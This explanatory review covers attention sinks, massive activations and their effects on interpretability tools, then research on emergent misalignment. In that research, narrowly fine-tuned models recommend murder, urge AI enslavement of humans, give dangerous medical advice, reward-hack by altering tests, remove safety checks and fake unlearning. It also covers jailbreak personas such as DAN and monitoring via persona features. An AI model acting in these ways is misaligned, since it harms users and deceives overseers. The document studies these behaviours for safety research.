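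When a network produces massive activations just before full attention and removes them afterward, it seems to be using them for that step. This fits the mechanism in Llama-3-8B, but it doesn't show that attention sinks always require massive activations. The researchers chose which token to track by its share of attention, and they did not test whether a hybrid network could learn to form sinks another way.

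When Su and colleagues set the first token's four largest activations to zero before each full-attention layer in six hybrid models, average accuracy on ten tasks fell from 51.6% to 29.4%. Accuracy fell most on tasks that require finding a detail in a long text, dropping from 36.9% to 4.3% on one of them. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, it fell only from 70.1% to 66.8%. When they instead zeroed four random activations in two of the models, performance stayed close to normal.

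Gated attention is only partly successful in hybrid models. Adding gates to the full-attention layers made the activation peaks much smaller, but a weak peak remained throughout training. Qwen3.5 has such gates built in, and its activations still rise before the full-attention layers.

Su and colleagues then kept the activations high between one full-attention layer and the next, instead of deleting them. Without retraining, average accuracy on four retrieval tasks rose from 35.3% to 37.1%, with most of the gain coming from two of the tasks. The method isn't practical yet, because the model must process each text twice, first normally to get the activation values and then again with those values preserved.

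## Were sinks and massive activations foreseeable, and do they matter for alignment?

Attention sinks got their name in 2023 and massive activations in 2024, but people who analysed or compressed language models had already been finding them, or closely related phenomena, for years.

### Separators, outliers and rounding errors

*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) examined all 144 attention heads of a standard BERT model on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. Each passage contained two separators, special tokens that mark the end of a piece of text. In layers 6 to 10, these two tokens received more than half of the attention, whereas an even split across a 128-token passage would have given them 1/64.

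Clark and colleagues speculated that attending to a separator was a no-op, partly because a head that linked direct objects to their verbs mostly attended to a separator for words that weren't nouns. If separators instead collected a summary of the text for other heads to read, heads should have attended broadly over the passage when they updated a separator, but over 90% of their attention went to the separators themselves. Clark and colleagues also calculated how strongly BERT's loss would respond to a small change in each attention weight. From layer 5 onwards, the loss hardly responded to changes in attention to separators. Their explanation is essentially the off-switch account, and it came four years before the name "attention sink". *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) describes a similar pattern in BERT's last layer.

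Researchers first noticed outsized activations while studying *pruning*, which makes a model smaller by setting some of its weights to zero. Several studies had found that transformers tolerate pruning, but in *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) reported an exception that they called unexpected. In RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, they zeroed the 24 weights that scale and shift a single dimension of the layers' outputs. The loss rose from 1.99 to 5.23, compared with an average of 2.03 when they did the same to an ordinary dimension. Zeroing the weights for both of the model's outlier dimensions raised it to 7.85.

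Engineers who tried to store models in fewer bits had a more practical problem. The most common form of 8-bit *quantisation* scales a set of numbers so that the largest becomes 127, then rounds:

q = round(127 × x / largest magnitude)

After rounding and scaling back, the numbers 0.2, −0.3 and 1.0 become about 0.20, −0.30 and 1.00. If the set also contains 60, they become 0, −0.47 and 0.94, because the outlier leaves very little precision for the smaller numbers.

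Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, found that such outliers spread through all the layers of a transformer at around 6.7 billion parameters. Their fix was to keep the few dimensions with outliers in 16 bits, quantise everything else to 8, and use many separate scales instead of one. It had these effects on perplexity:

| Parameters | 125M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
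| Full precision (32 bits) | 25.65 | 15.91 | 14.43 | 13.30 | 12.45 |
| Ordinary 8-bit quantisation | 87.76 | 16.55 | 15.11 | 14.59 | 19.08 |
| Outlier dimensions kept in 16 bits | 25.83 | 15.93 | 14.44 | 13.24 | 12.45 |

With ordinary quantisation, the largest model did worse than models a tenth of its size. The smallest model also did badly, so systematic outliers aren't the only source of error. But when Dettmers and colleagues set the outlier dimensions to zero, perplexity rose by 600–1,000%, compared with about 0.1% when they zeroed the same number of random dimensions.

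These outliers resemble massive activations but are much smaller and more widespread. A sequence of about 2,000 tokens could contain 150,000 of them, spread over most of the tokens, while massive activations appear on only a few. Both occupy a handful of fixed dimensions, and the model fails without either. Earlier work had therefore clearly reported sinks and even proposed the leading explanation for them, but for massive activations it had reported only a closely related phenomenon.

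### Would the sum-to-one rule have been enough?

No safety scenario seems to have mentioned anything like a sink or an outlier dimension before researchers found them. Shi and colleagues trace the research on extreme activations from a 2021 study of similarity measures through work on quantisation. Safety appears in their history only with recent papers about sinks that were already known. This is unsurprising. The code-writing system in Shah and colleagues' story, for example, could deceive its reviewers in the same way with or without attention sinks, so the story would not lead anyone to look for them.

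Someone could have predicted attention sinks from the design of attention. "Attention Is All You Need" gave the softmax formula in 2017, and that formula forces each head to put its attention somewhere. A careful reader might have forecast that when a head looks for a rare pattern and the pattern is missing, the head will attend to some token that is always present and write almost nothing. The head that links objects to verbs would have confirmed this specific prediction.

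Ran-Milo's proof supports the idea that the reasoning was available in advance, because it makes few assumptions. It applies to any attention mechanism in which the weights always add up to at least some fixed positive amount and an extra token never increases the weight on the existing ones. But Ran-Milo had the benefit of hindsight, having modelled the task on heads that other researchers had already observed.

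The sum-to-one rule also allows other outcomes. A head with nothing relevant to attend to could spread its attention over the whole text, and Clark and colleagues found heads in BERT's lower layers that gave no single word more than about 10% of their attention. Barbero and colleagues' models formed essentially no sinks when trained on short texts. Even someone who expected sinks would have had trouble predicting which token they would form on. In BERT, they formed mainly on the opening token in early layers, the separator in middle layers, and full stops and commas in late layers.

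Massive activations are harder to derive. The rule doesn't constrain the size of activations, and Sun and colleagues trained models that had sinks without very large activations. Predicting massive activations would have required working out how the MLP and normalisation make such large values useful, which researchers did only after observing them.

Sinks could therefore have been predicted, in principle, from the mathematics of attention, but nobody is known to have done so. Scenario-based analysis did not contribute to the discovery of either sinks or massive activations.

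### Distorted measurements

The most direct connection to alignment is through the tools that researchers use to look inside models. One of these tools is cosine similarity, which is a sum with one term for each dimension:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + u₃v₃ + …) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

If one dimension is huge in two vectors, it can contribute more to their cosine similarity than all the others combined. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) measured this effect on 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, a language model with 768 dimensions, one dimension accounted for more than 99% of the average similarity. In the last layer, one dimension had an average value of 180, while the rest averaged about −0.08.

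A large constant would push every similarity towards 1 but might not change the ranking of pairs. So Timkey and van Schijndel also removed the dominant dimension and checked how well the new similarities predicted the old ones. In XLNet's last layer, the new similarities explained less than 3% of the variation in the old ones. Removing the dimension replaced most of the pairs ranked as most similar.

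The dimensions that dominated similarity were also not the ones that mattered most to the model's predictions. Kovaleva and colleagues did break models by disabling such dimensions, but they disabled each one in every layer. Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed each dimension in one late layer at a time, when little computation remained to be disturbed.

The correction is simple. For each dimension, one subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation:

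z = (x − μ) / σ

After this step, the similarities better matched people's judgements of which words are alike, and the late layers no longer seemed to represent words badly. An alignment researcher who skips it could compare a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, get a similarity of 0.99 and conclude that little had changed, even though the score reflects one dimension that was unlikely to change.

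*A Primer in BERTology* (2020) reports that many studies of attention left out special tokens such as separators and looked only at attention between words. Clark and colleagues did this too when they tested which grammatical relations each head follows, and reported that it made little difference for most heads. The primer objects that if attention to special tokens affects the model's output, researchers can't safely draw conclusions from the rest alone. Excluding the sink is reasonable for finding which words a head connects, but it is riskier for judging how important the head is, because a head that looks active after the exclusion may be inactive almost all the time.

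SAEs, probes and steering could suffer from similar distortions, but we can't infer how badly from the measurements for cosine similarity. The largest activation in Llama-2-7B is about 2,600. If an SAE trained to minimise squared error got it wrong by 1%, that would add nearly 700 to its error. Replacing an ordinary token's entire vector with zeros would add only about 160, assuming all 4,096 entries are of the median size of 0.2. Training would then mostly reduce the error on a few nearly constant numbers, unless the researchers rescaled the activations or left out the tokens that contain them.

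A *probe*, a small classifier trained on activations, is probably less vulnerable because it can learn to give a huge dimension a tiny weight. Steering can go wrong when researchers choose the direction, which they often do by subtracting the average activations on one set of texts from the average on another. The largest activation in Llama-2-7B varies between texts by hundreds of times the size of a typical activation, so averages that include the first token could differ for reasons unrelated to the trait being steered.

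### Repeated words and harmful fine-tuning

Sinks also help explain why a deployed language model, when asked to repeat one word many times, may stop repeating it and produce unrelated text. Nasr and colleagues reported in 2023 that ChatGPT sometimes revealed memorised training data when prompted this way.

In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trace the failure to the mechanism that builds the sink. In Llama-2, heads in the first layer tend to attend to tokens unlike the current one, so the first token stands out because it can attend only to itself. Yona and colleagues prove that as a run of identical tokens gets longer, the vector of its last token approaches the vector that token would have if it stood alone, which makes it resemble a first token. The MLP then gives the repeated tokens the very large activations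 normally found on the first token, and later layers attend to them as sinks.

This fits Gu and colleagues' finding that a text made of one repeated token has no sink, since no copy stands out from the rest.

To test the explanation, Yona and colleagues switched off the few neurons that write the large values. This shrank the values on both the first token and the repeated tokens, so the same neurons are responsible for both. They also designed a milder repair that leaves the first token alone and holds one such neuron at its normal level everywhere else. On five standard benchmarks and three models, the repair never lowered a score by more than 1.83 points, and some scores rose slightly. Mistral's scores fell on all five benchmarks, by up to 1.11 points.

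These benchmarks measure only the repair's side effects. The evidence that it prevents the failure consists of sample outputs, and repeating some words doesn't create a sink even without the repair. Yona and colleagues also say it remains unclear how extra sinks lead a model to reveal training data. Still, a developer who only blocked repetitive prompts would leave the faulty mechanism in place, and the researchers found that mechanism only by looking inside the model.

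Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, used sinks for defence. Many companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, and a small number of harmful examples in the data can undo the model's safety training. For each attention head, Liu and colleagues measured the average attention that other tokens gave the sink, once on harmful answers to dangerous requests and once on refusals. Call the first average minus the second d. Their method penalises heads in which d is positive:

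total loss = loss on the customer's examples + λ × average of max(0, d) over all heads

They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 1,000 examples, most of them school mathematics and 10% of them harmful. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model gave unsafe answers to 27.6% of malicious requests it had not seen before. With the penalty, this fell to 8.9%, while the best of six other defences reached 14.8%. Accuracy on the mathematics problems was 68.5% with the penalty and 64.7% with ordinary fine-tuning. The penalty also worked on Gemma and Qwen models.

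It is less clear that the defence works because of sinks. The rate of unsafe answers also fell when the customer's data contained nothing harmful, from 15.1% to 5.5%, so the penalty does more than stop a model from learning bad examples. It may act partly as safety training, since the model processes extra harmful answers and refusals at every step. Those texts came from the same source as the harmful examples in the customer's data, which a real defender couldn't count on. Still, the defence also worked on two other sets of test questions, where unsafe answers fell from about 29% to 9.5% and from 31% to 13%.

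The evidence that heads with a positive d cause harmful behaviour is unclear. Liu and colleagues say in one place that switching these heads off made the model more harmful, and in another that the same experiment made it less harmful. They also note that the number of these heads rises with the share of harmful data, but in their example it rises only from 553 to 580 as the share goes from zero to a half. The defence could be useful even if this explanation is wrong.

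Sinks can also undermine safety measures. One such measure is *unlearning*, further training meant to remove specific knowledge from a model. *Forgetting to Forget* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested open-weight models on benchmarks and found that someone who controls this training can exploit sinks to make a model appear to have forgotten knowledge it still has.

### Does compression change safety behaviour?

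Dettmers and colleagues evaluated their 8-bit models by perplexity and by accuracy on standard tasks. Neither measure would necessarily reveal a change in how often a model refuses dangerous requests. Perplexity averages over ordinary text, where such requests are rare.

Mishandling outliers can hurt performance on some tasks much more than others. Kovaleva and colleagues disabled each of BERT's two outlier dimensions in versions of the model fine-tuned for different tasks. Disabling one lowered the score by 23.4 points on judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, but by only 2.2 on judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Disabling the other lowered the scores by 4.4 and 22.2 points, respectively. A good score on one task therefore doesn't show that compression has preserved the model's other behavior, presumably including refusals. However, none of these experiments tested refusals,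 so they don't establish whether compressing a model around its outliers makes it less safe.

The order of the steps also matters. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled both dimensions before fine-tuning, BERT learned to do without them and lost at most 2.9 points on any task. It lost up to 44 points when they disabled the dimensions after fine-tuning. Companies usually compress a model after its safety training, which is the order that hurt BERT more, so the practical answer is to repeat the safety tests on the compressed model.

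### Are these just engineering facts?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still deny that sinks and massive activations matter much for alignment. We can't learn from them what a model is trying to do. The known problems are easy to fix by standardising the activations, keeping a few dimensions in 16 bits, or holding one neuron steady. New designs such as gated attention remove most sinks, and there is no reason to think that a model with gates would be less likely to deceive its developers. In Su and colleagues' survey of sinks, only one of the nine areas of application covers safety and robustness.

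The sceptic is right that nothing in the research on sinks bears on whether a model has hidden goals. The defence against harmful fine-tuning is the only result here that directly reduces harmful behaviour. But researchers who look for hidden goals have to do so in activations, and a measure that depends 99% on one meaningless dimension can hide the difference they are looking for. The problem is easy to fix, but only for researchers who know about it. In 2019, Ethayarajh reported that any two words look almost identical in GPT-2's final layer. This seemed to be a general property of the model's representations until Timkey and van Schijndel showed that a few dimensions were responsible.

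Designs without sinks should make activations easier to measure, and a model that doesn't form sinks can't fail by forming them in the wrong place. But Liu and colleagues think their defence works on different models because sinks are everywhere in current ones. One could still calculate their penalty for a gated model, since it only needs the token that receives the most attention, but it might no longer protect the model.

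## What changes inside a model that becomes broadly misaligned after narrow training?

Emergent misalignment is more directly relevant to a model's goals than attention sinks are. Researchers noticed it because a model started recommending murder.

In early 2025, Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's chat models, on 6,000 requests for help with code. Every answer in the training data was code with a security hole, without any comment or explanation. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026) reports that the model learned the task, writing insecure code more than 80% of the time. The researchers had expected it to learn nothing else. But when a user said they were fed up with their husband, the model suggested hiring a hitman, and when another asked for its philosophical thoughts, it wrote that AIs should enslave humans.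 On eight questions unrelated to code, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. For a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%.

### What counts as emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues compared this model with three others: one trained on secure code, one trained on the same insecure code but with users who explicitly asked for it (for a security lesson, say), and one trained to comply with harmful requests. None of them became misaligned in the same way. The second comparison is the most informative, because the assistant writes the same code for an innocent reason. The researchers therefore suspect that the misalignment comes from the intent the examples imply, not from the code alone.

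Emergent misalignment differs from a simple loss of refusals. A model trained to comply will help a user who asks for something harmful, but it rarely volunteers harm. The insecure-code model usually still refused explicit harmful requests, yet it gave malicious answers to people who had asked for nothing harmful. Its misbehaviour was also diffuse and served no particular goal, unlike that of the code-writing system in Shah and colleagues' scenario.

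Fine-tuning on sequences of numbers can also cause misalignment. Betley and colleagues told GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue about 15,000 number sequences. Its continuations often included 666 and 911. They then deleted the instruction and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the numbers alone. The resulting models gave misaligned answers, most often when the question's format resembled the training data. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that numbers from a misaligned model can cause misalignment even after researchers filter out those with known bad associations.

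A model can become broadly misaligned without first being trained as an assistant. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model that had only been through pre-training. The fine-tuned model replied to everything with code, so they had to put their questions inside a small web program. It often gave misaligned answers, though some were hard to classify. One was a line of code that makes a web page display the message "join my cult", which is both insecure code and a worrying thing to write.

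### Was the effect real in smaller models?

The early results were open to doubt. The most misaligned open-weight model in the original work, a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B trained as an assistant, gave misaligned answers only about 6% of the time, and a third of its answers were incoherent. Training on insecure code did not have this effect on the ordinary chat model of the same size. One critic also said that GPT-4o's 20% rate came from questions the researchers had selected, and that the rate was 5.7% on a set they had fixed in advance. Asking the model to answer as Python code raised the rate but also made the test more like the training.

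In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues used better datasets to raise the low rates of misalignment seen in earlier work. The datasets contained bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. In one medical example, the advice to a parent whose child has swallowed a cleaning product is to give the child vinegar. Fine-tuning on these datasets produced misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and 99% of answers were coherent, compared with 67% with earlier datasets. The effect appeared in three model families, including in a model with only half a billion parameters.

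It also needed very little change to the model. Turner and colleagues could produce it with a *rank-1 adapter*, which leaves the original weights alone and adds a small correction to one of the model's weight matrices:

Wx becomes Wx + u(v · x)

Here x is the input, and u and v are learned vectors. The input affects only the size of the correction, which always points along u. So adding a single direction in varying amounts was enough to make a model broadly misaligned.

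These datasets do less to address the complaint about the test questions, because a model that has learned to give bad medical advice doesn't have to generalise far to give bad advice about money or marriage, and most of the test questions invite advice or opinions. But about 90% of the misaligned answers from the extreme-sports model had nothing to do with sport, and recommending a kayak trip without a life jacket is quite different from recommending a murder. The result is less surprising if one already thinks of "giving bad advice" as a single behaviour.

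### Bad advice in eight subjects

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for a cause inside the model. They first widened the range of training data. GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions for each of eight subjects (health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science), along with a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each question.

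One user asks about nosebleeds after using a sauna. The obviously wrong answer is to spend more time in the sauna, while the subtly wrong one is to take a daily aspirin beforehand to thin the blood, which sounds informed but would make the bleeding worse.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on each dataset separately and tested it on 44 questions. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. Expressing a desire for more power did not count on its own. Another model graded the answers, and the researchers resampled incoherent ones and checked the worst answers by hand.

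Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, but no set of correct answers did. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme or counterfeit banknotes. The advice datasets had a stronger effect than insecure code, and the researchers attribute the difference to how they generated the data.

Training on subtly wrong answers led to slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong ones. This may be partly due to the scoring. Models trained on obviously wrong answers more often gave absurd or satirical responses, which the grader put in a separate category that didn't count as misaligned.

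Safety training had little effect on how misaligned the model became. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, which OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, it scored 7% for misalignment because it behaved badly in a few narrow areas. After fine-tuning on wrong answers, it became about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version.

### Rewarding wrong answers

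A model that learns from 6,000 complete answers might just be copying the character of whatever wrote them. Reinforcement learning removes that possibility, because the model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each. Wang and colleagues used it to train o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, with a grader that rewarded insecure code or inaccurate advice on health, law or cars.

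Misalignment increased as training went on, except in the health run, where training collapsed and the model never learned to earn high scores. A score carries far less information than a written answer, so the researchers infer that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has a representation of it. In this experiment, the helpful-only version of o3-mini became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that a model's starting character matters more when it learns from its own answers.

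Before this training, o3-mini often wrote in its reasoning that it was ChatGPT. Afterwards, it sometimes mentioned another character there, such as a "bad boy persona", "AntiGPT" or "DAN" ("Do Anything Now", a role that users ask chatbots to play to get around their rules).

### Do ordinary human mistakes have the same effect?

Nearly all this training data came from language models that researchers had told to be wrong. A company is more likely to train on people's honest mistakes, so Wang and colleagues also used real functions with security holes, naturally occurring bad answers to mathematics questions and several harmless human-written datasets.

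Some of the resulting models scored high for misalignment, but they were also incoherent, and harmless data had nearly as much effect as flawed data. Among models that stayed coherent, the score was below 1% for every dataset. Many of the answers scored as misaligned were more odd than malicious. When asked how to keep a neighbour off the lawn, a model trained on harmless Python code recommended putting up a "no trespassing" sign and then urinating on the lawn every morning.

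When GPT-4o lightly reworded some of the human answers, both incoherence and misalignment fell. The researchers therefore think the problem came from text unlike the model's own and was probably separate from emergent misalignment. They don't rule out that human data could cause emergent misalignment, especially if it were more clearly malicious. So far, the evidence that accidental errors cause it is much weaker than the evidence from synthetic data.

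### From two million features to ten

"Writing insecure code" and "being evil" are different concepts to people, so Wang and colleagues looked for a concept in the model that covers both. They trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base version, using 136 billion tokens of text. The SAE had 2.1 million features, of which at most 64 could be active on any token. They used the base version because they expected the relevant concepts to form during pre-training.

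They then ran GPT-4o on the 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and calculated for each feature

rise = average activation after − average activation before

They averaged each feature's rise across nine misaligned models, one trained on insecure code and each of the others on a different set of obviously wrong advice. They then numbered the features by average rise, with the largest as #1.

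A feature's activation can increase without causing the misalignment, so the researchers tested the top 1,000 features by steering the original GPT-4o with each one. They steered at every token, at a strength of 0.4 times the typical size of the model's activations, and graded the answers. They kept the 40 features that caused the most misalignment and tried each at strengths from 0.05 to 0.75, using the highest that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. Adding any of the ten features that remained made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better.

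This table lists the ten features with the texts that activate them most. The last column gives each one's rank when Wang and colleagues repeated the first step on samples of the fine-tuning data, without using the test questions.

| Feature | Name | Texts that activate it | Rank from training data alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| #10 | Toxic persona | Toxic speech, dysfunctional relationships | 58 |
| #31 | Sarcasm/satire | Sarcasm in reported speech | 45 |
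| #55 | Sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic fan fiction, comic dialogue | 47 |
| #89 | Sarcastic advice | Satire that recommends reckless schemes | 73 |
| #249 | Understatement | Fiction that plays down serious events | 322 |
| #269 | Scathing review | Snide reviews | 316 |
| #274 | Conflict in fiction | Fan fiction | below 1,000 |
| #340 | "What not to do" | The opposite of common sense | 795 |
| #401 | Miscellaneous fiction | Mixed narrative | 573 |
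| #573 | First-person narrative | Reflective prose and dialogue | below 1,000 |

### The toxic persona

Feature #10 had the strongest effect. In pre-training text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In one example, two Second World War airmen joke about firing on mansions and watching the windows rattle. The activation extends over long stretches of text, doesn't depend on particular words, and is often strongest on tokens that look harmless.

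In conversations with chatbots, the feature responds to *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its rules, and especially to those that ask the model to play a character who has no rules. Wang and colleagues tested this on 15,000 jailbreak prompts and 15,000 ordinary ones. The feature's peak activation was higher on a random character-based jailbreak than on a random ordinary prompt 96% of the time, and higher than on a random jailbreak of another kind 93% of the time. The researchers call it a persona feature because it is consistently linked to a specific type of character, both in these prompts and in the pre-training text.

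GPT-4o with this feature turned up writes like a comic-book villain. Offered one wish, it asked for unlimited control over everyone's lives.

Sarcasm fits in this list because sarcastic advice also recommends things that nobody should do. In chat data, the three main sarcasm features are most active when a user asks for a sarcastic assistant. These features overlap more than random features do, but they aren't duplicates and they have different effects. Adding the toxic persona feature makes the model recommend more crimes without making more factual errors, while adding feature #31 does produce factual errors.

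The training data also affect which features become more active. Training on obviously wrong advice mainly increases the activation of the sarcasm features, while training on subtly wrong advice increases that of the "understatement" feature. This fits the finding that models trained on obviously wrong advice give more absurd answers. However, no fine-tuned model behaved just like the original model steered with one feature, and Wang and colleagues say they have only a limited understanding of how the features combine.

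### Why training turns it up

Fine-tuning favors changes that lower the loss, so Wang and colleagues tested whether the toxic persona feature lowers it. They added the feature to the original GPT-4o, changed nothing else, and measured how well the model predicted each dataset. The loss fell on every set of wrong advice and rose on almost every set of correct advice. Fine-tuning on wrong advice therefore directly favors activating this feature.

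Their explanation begins in pre-training, when the model has to predict the words of all kinds of people and so learns to represent many characters, including unpleasant ones. A villainous doctor would give bad medical advice, so when a model is fine-tuned on bad medical advice, one easy way for it to predict the data is to activate its representation of a villain. This also brings out the villain's opinions on unrelated subjects, such as husbands and world domination. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that narrow fine-tuning erodes the model's safety alignment.

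The original study looked only at features that became more active. *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a December 2025 follow-up from OpenAI, examines those that became less active, many of which concern answering questions and giving advice. The one that fell most, #-1, is the most active feature on the marker that opens each of the assistant's replies. When the researchers restored it, misalignment dropped below 1% in all their misaligned models, and so did incoherence.

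The reverse experiment, subtracting many of the best of these features from the original model, did little to misalign it. OpenAI concludes that the toxic features drive misalignment and the assistant features protect against it. Bad-advice training seems to replace one character with another, so a complete description has to include both.

### An early warning

If the toxic persona's activation rises before a model visibly misbehaves, developers could use it as an early warning. Wang and colleagues tested this by mixing good and bad examples in datasets of 6,000. With subtly wrong health advice, the model became misaligned when a quarter of the examples were bad. With insecure code, it took three quarters. But in both cases, the persona's activation had already risen substantially at 5% bad examples (300), when the misalignment score was still 0%.

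The feature rose even in models that had finished training on 5% bad data and, by this test, behaved well. These models would have become misaligned if the researchers had used much more bad data, so a developer who saw the feature rise would have good reason to inspect the dataset, but might discard a good model by throwing it away. The result shows that the feature is more sensitive than the test, but not how often it would raise a false alarm in practice.

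A second experiment is better evidence that monitoring the toxic persona can detect something the misalignment evaluation misses. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of reward hacking, with code that passes its tests by altering them, skipping them or hard-coding the expected answers. The model scored 0% for misalignment, but the toxic persona was more active than in a model trained on honest solutions, though less active than in the broadly misaligned models.

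Other tests did find bad behaviour in the reward-hacking model. It more often claimed to know things it could only have learned with tools it didn't have, was more willing to remove safety checks that got in the way of a goal, and invented more facts about events after its training. Turning up the toxic persona feature in the original GPT-4o made the last two problems worse, but not the first. The feature was therefore a correct sign that something was wrong, but only a partial guide to what it was.

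An alarm based on the rise in feature #10, the toxic persona, separated every misaligned model from every aligned one when the researchers had good and bad versions of the models to compare. This held across the subjects used for fine-tuning, and a single test question was usually enough. However, the researchers had used these same models to find the feature, so this isn't an independent test. In the models trained on human data, the feature hardly rose, even when the misalignment score was high. The researchers think those models have a separate problem. If so, the alarm was correct about emergent misalignment but would still have missed that problem.

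### Undoing the damage

Emergent misalignment is easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model they had trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on secure code, four examples per step. After 35 steps, its misalignment score had fallen to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. They report using 120 examples of secure code, although 35 steps of four would be 140. Correct health advice, though unrelated to code, worked almost as well, lowering the score to 0.5%.

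The repair was less complete than the scores suggest. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour took far longer than 35 steps to decline, and some hadn't fully returned to normal after 180. The model repaired with health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code, and its toxic persona became less active but didn't fully return to its original level. Training on an unrelated subject seems to stop the bad habit from spreading to other topics without fully removing it.

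Wang and colleagues advise developers to check the data most carefully near the end of training. A few hundred reliable examples at that stage might correct earlier damage, but bad examples might undo earlier work. The researchers don't claim that a little fine-tuning can fix every kind of misalignment.

Good behaviour can also spread from narrow training. In later work, OpenAI added a small amount of data demonstrating beneficial traits to a realistic reinforcement learning run. The model became more truthful and more open to correction, and it did better on dozens of other evaluations, including tests of deception and reward hacking. It improved in these ways even when the added data came from a single domain.

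### What made this case easy

Wang and colleagues call their study a relatively straightforward audit. They knew what misbehaviour to look for, and it was common enough to appear without thousands of samples. Another model could detect it, and a suitable list of questions already existed. The fine-tuning was also short and narrow, so the model's internal representations had changed little and the misaligned ones were likely to stand out. After months of varied training, thousands of features might become more active for harmless reasons, and an SAE trained on the base model might no longer describe the activations well.

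Ranking features by how much they rise has a weakness even in the easy case. The features that rise most aren't necessarily those that cause the behaviour, so the shortlist of 1,000 could leave out the most important ones. Two of the researchers, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, tried to fix this with a method that needs only one model. They took prompts to which a misaligned model sometimes gave a good answer and sometimes a bad one, and estimated how much each feature had contributed to each answer:

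contribution ≈ −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here d is the feature's direction, a is the activation vector and ā is its average over many prompts. The vector g measures how the loss on the answer responds to small changes in the activations. If g · d is −0.5 and the activation along d is 3 where the average is 1, the contribution is 0.5 × 2 = 1. Returning the feature to its average would then raise the loss on that answer by about 1, making the model less likely to give it. Features that contribute much more to the bad answers than to the good ones are candidate causes of the misalignment.

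With only 35 pairs of answers from a model trained on inaccurate health information, this method found more features that could steer misalignment than the old ranking did. The strongest, which Dupre la Tour and Mossing labelled "provocative", is active on angry political writing. It was also the strongest in a separate model that agreed with users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. They found this surprising, since flattering a user doesn't much resemble threatening humanity.

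The method still requires someone to sort good answers from bad. Without that sorting, a search using only the training data ranked the toxic persona and the three main sarcasm features among the top 100 of 2.1 million (last column of the table above), and a person could read the texts behind 100 features in a day or so. But an auditor who doesn't know what a model is doing wrong wouldn't know what to grade when steering it, and Wang and colleagues say they don't know how well that second step would work.

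## Do persona features explain emergent misalignment?

The steering experiments in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* show that a persona feature can misalign a model. It is harder to show that fine-tuning misaligns a model by changing its character, and some researchers doubt that "character" is the right word for what changes.

### The assistant as a character

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) turn the idea into a general theory of AI assistants. They work at Anthropic, which develops Claude, and do not claim the idea is new. They propose that post-training selects and refines one of the characters the model learned in pre-training, "the Assistant", who answers users. In their theory, one can predict what an AI assistant will do by asking what this character would do.

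In this theory, each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. Characters who would probably have given that answer become more likely, and the others become less likely, roughly as in Bayes' rule:

P(character | answer) ∝ P(answer | character) × P(character)

Suppose a model starts with a 1% probability that the Assistant is malicious, 9% that it is careless and 90% that it is competent. A malicious Assistant would write vulnerable code without being asked with 80% probability, a careless one with 30% and a competent one with 1%.

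| Vulnerable answers in training | Malicious | Careless | Competent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| 1 | 18% | 61% | 20% |
| 3 | 68% | 32% | about 0% |

Carelessness is the best explanation for one example of flawed code, but malice becomes the best explanation after three, because a careless programmer would have got at least one of them right. The model then answers other questions maliciously too.

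If the user had asked for vulnerable code, all three characters would be about equally likely to write it, so training on it would hardly change their probabilities. This matches Betley and colleagues' comparison, in which users asked for insecure code and the model stayed aligned. The theory also covers harmless cases. A model trained to use archaic bird names may answer other questions as if it were the 19th century, for example by giving the number of US states as 38.

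Taken literally, however, the calculation implies that the probability of malice would be practically 100% after 6,000 examples, yet GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 20% of the time. The calculation also leaves out a character who always writes vulnerable code but is otherwise decent. Even if this character started with a probability of only one in 10,000, it would become more probable than the malicious one after 21 examples, because it predicts the data better. The calculation therefore doesn't explain why models don't learn to misbehave only when writing code.

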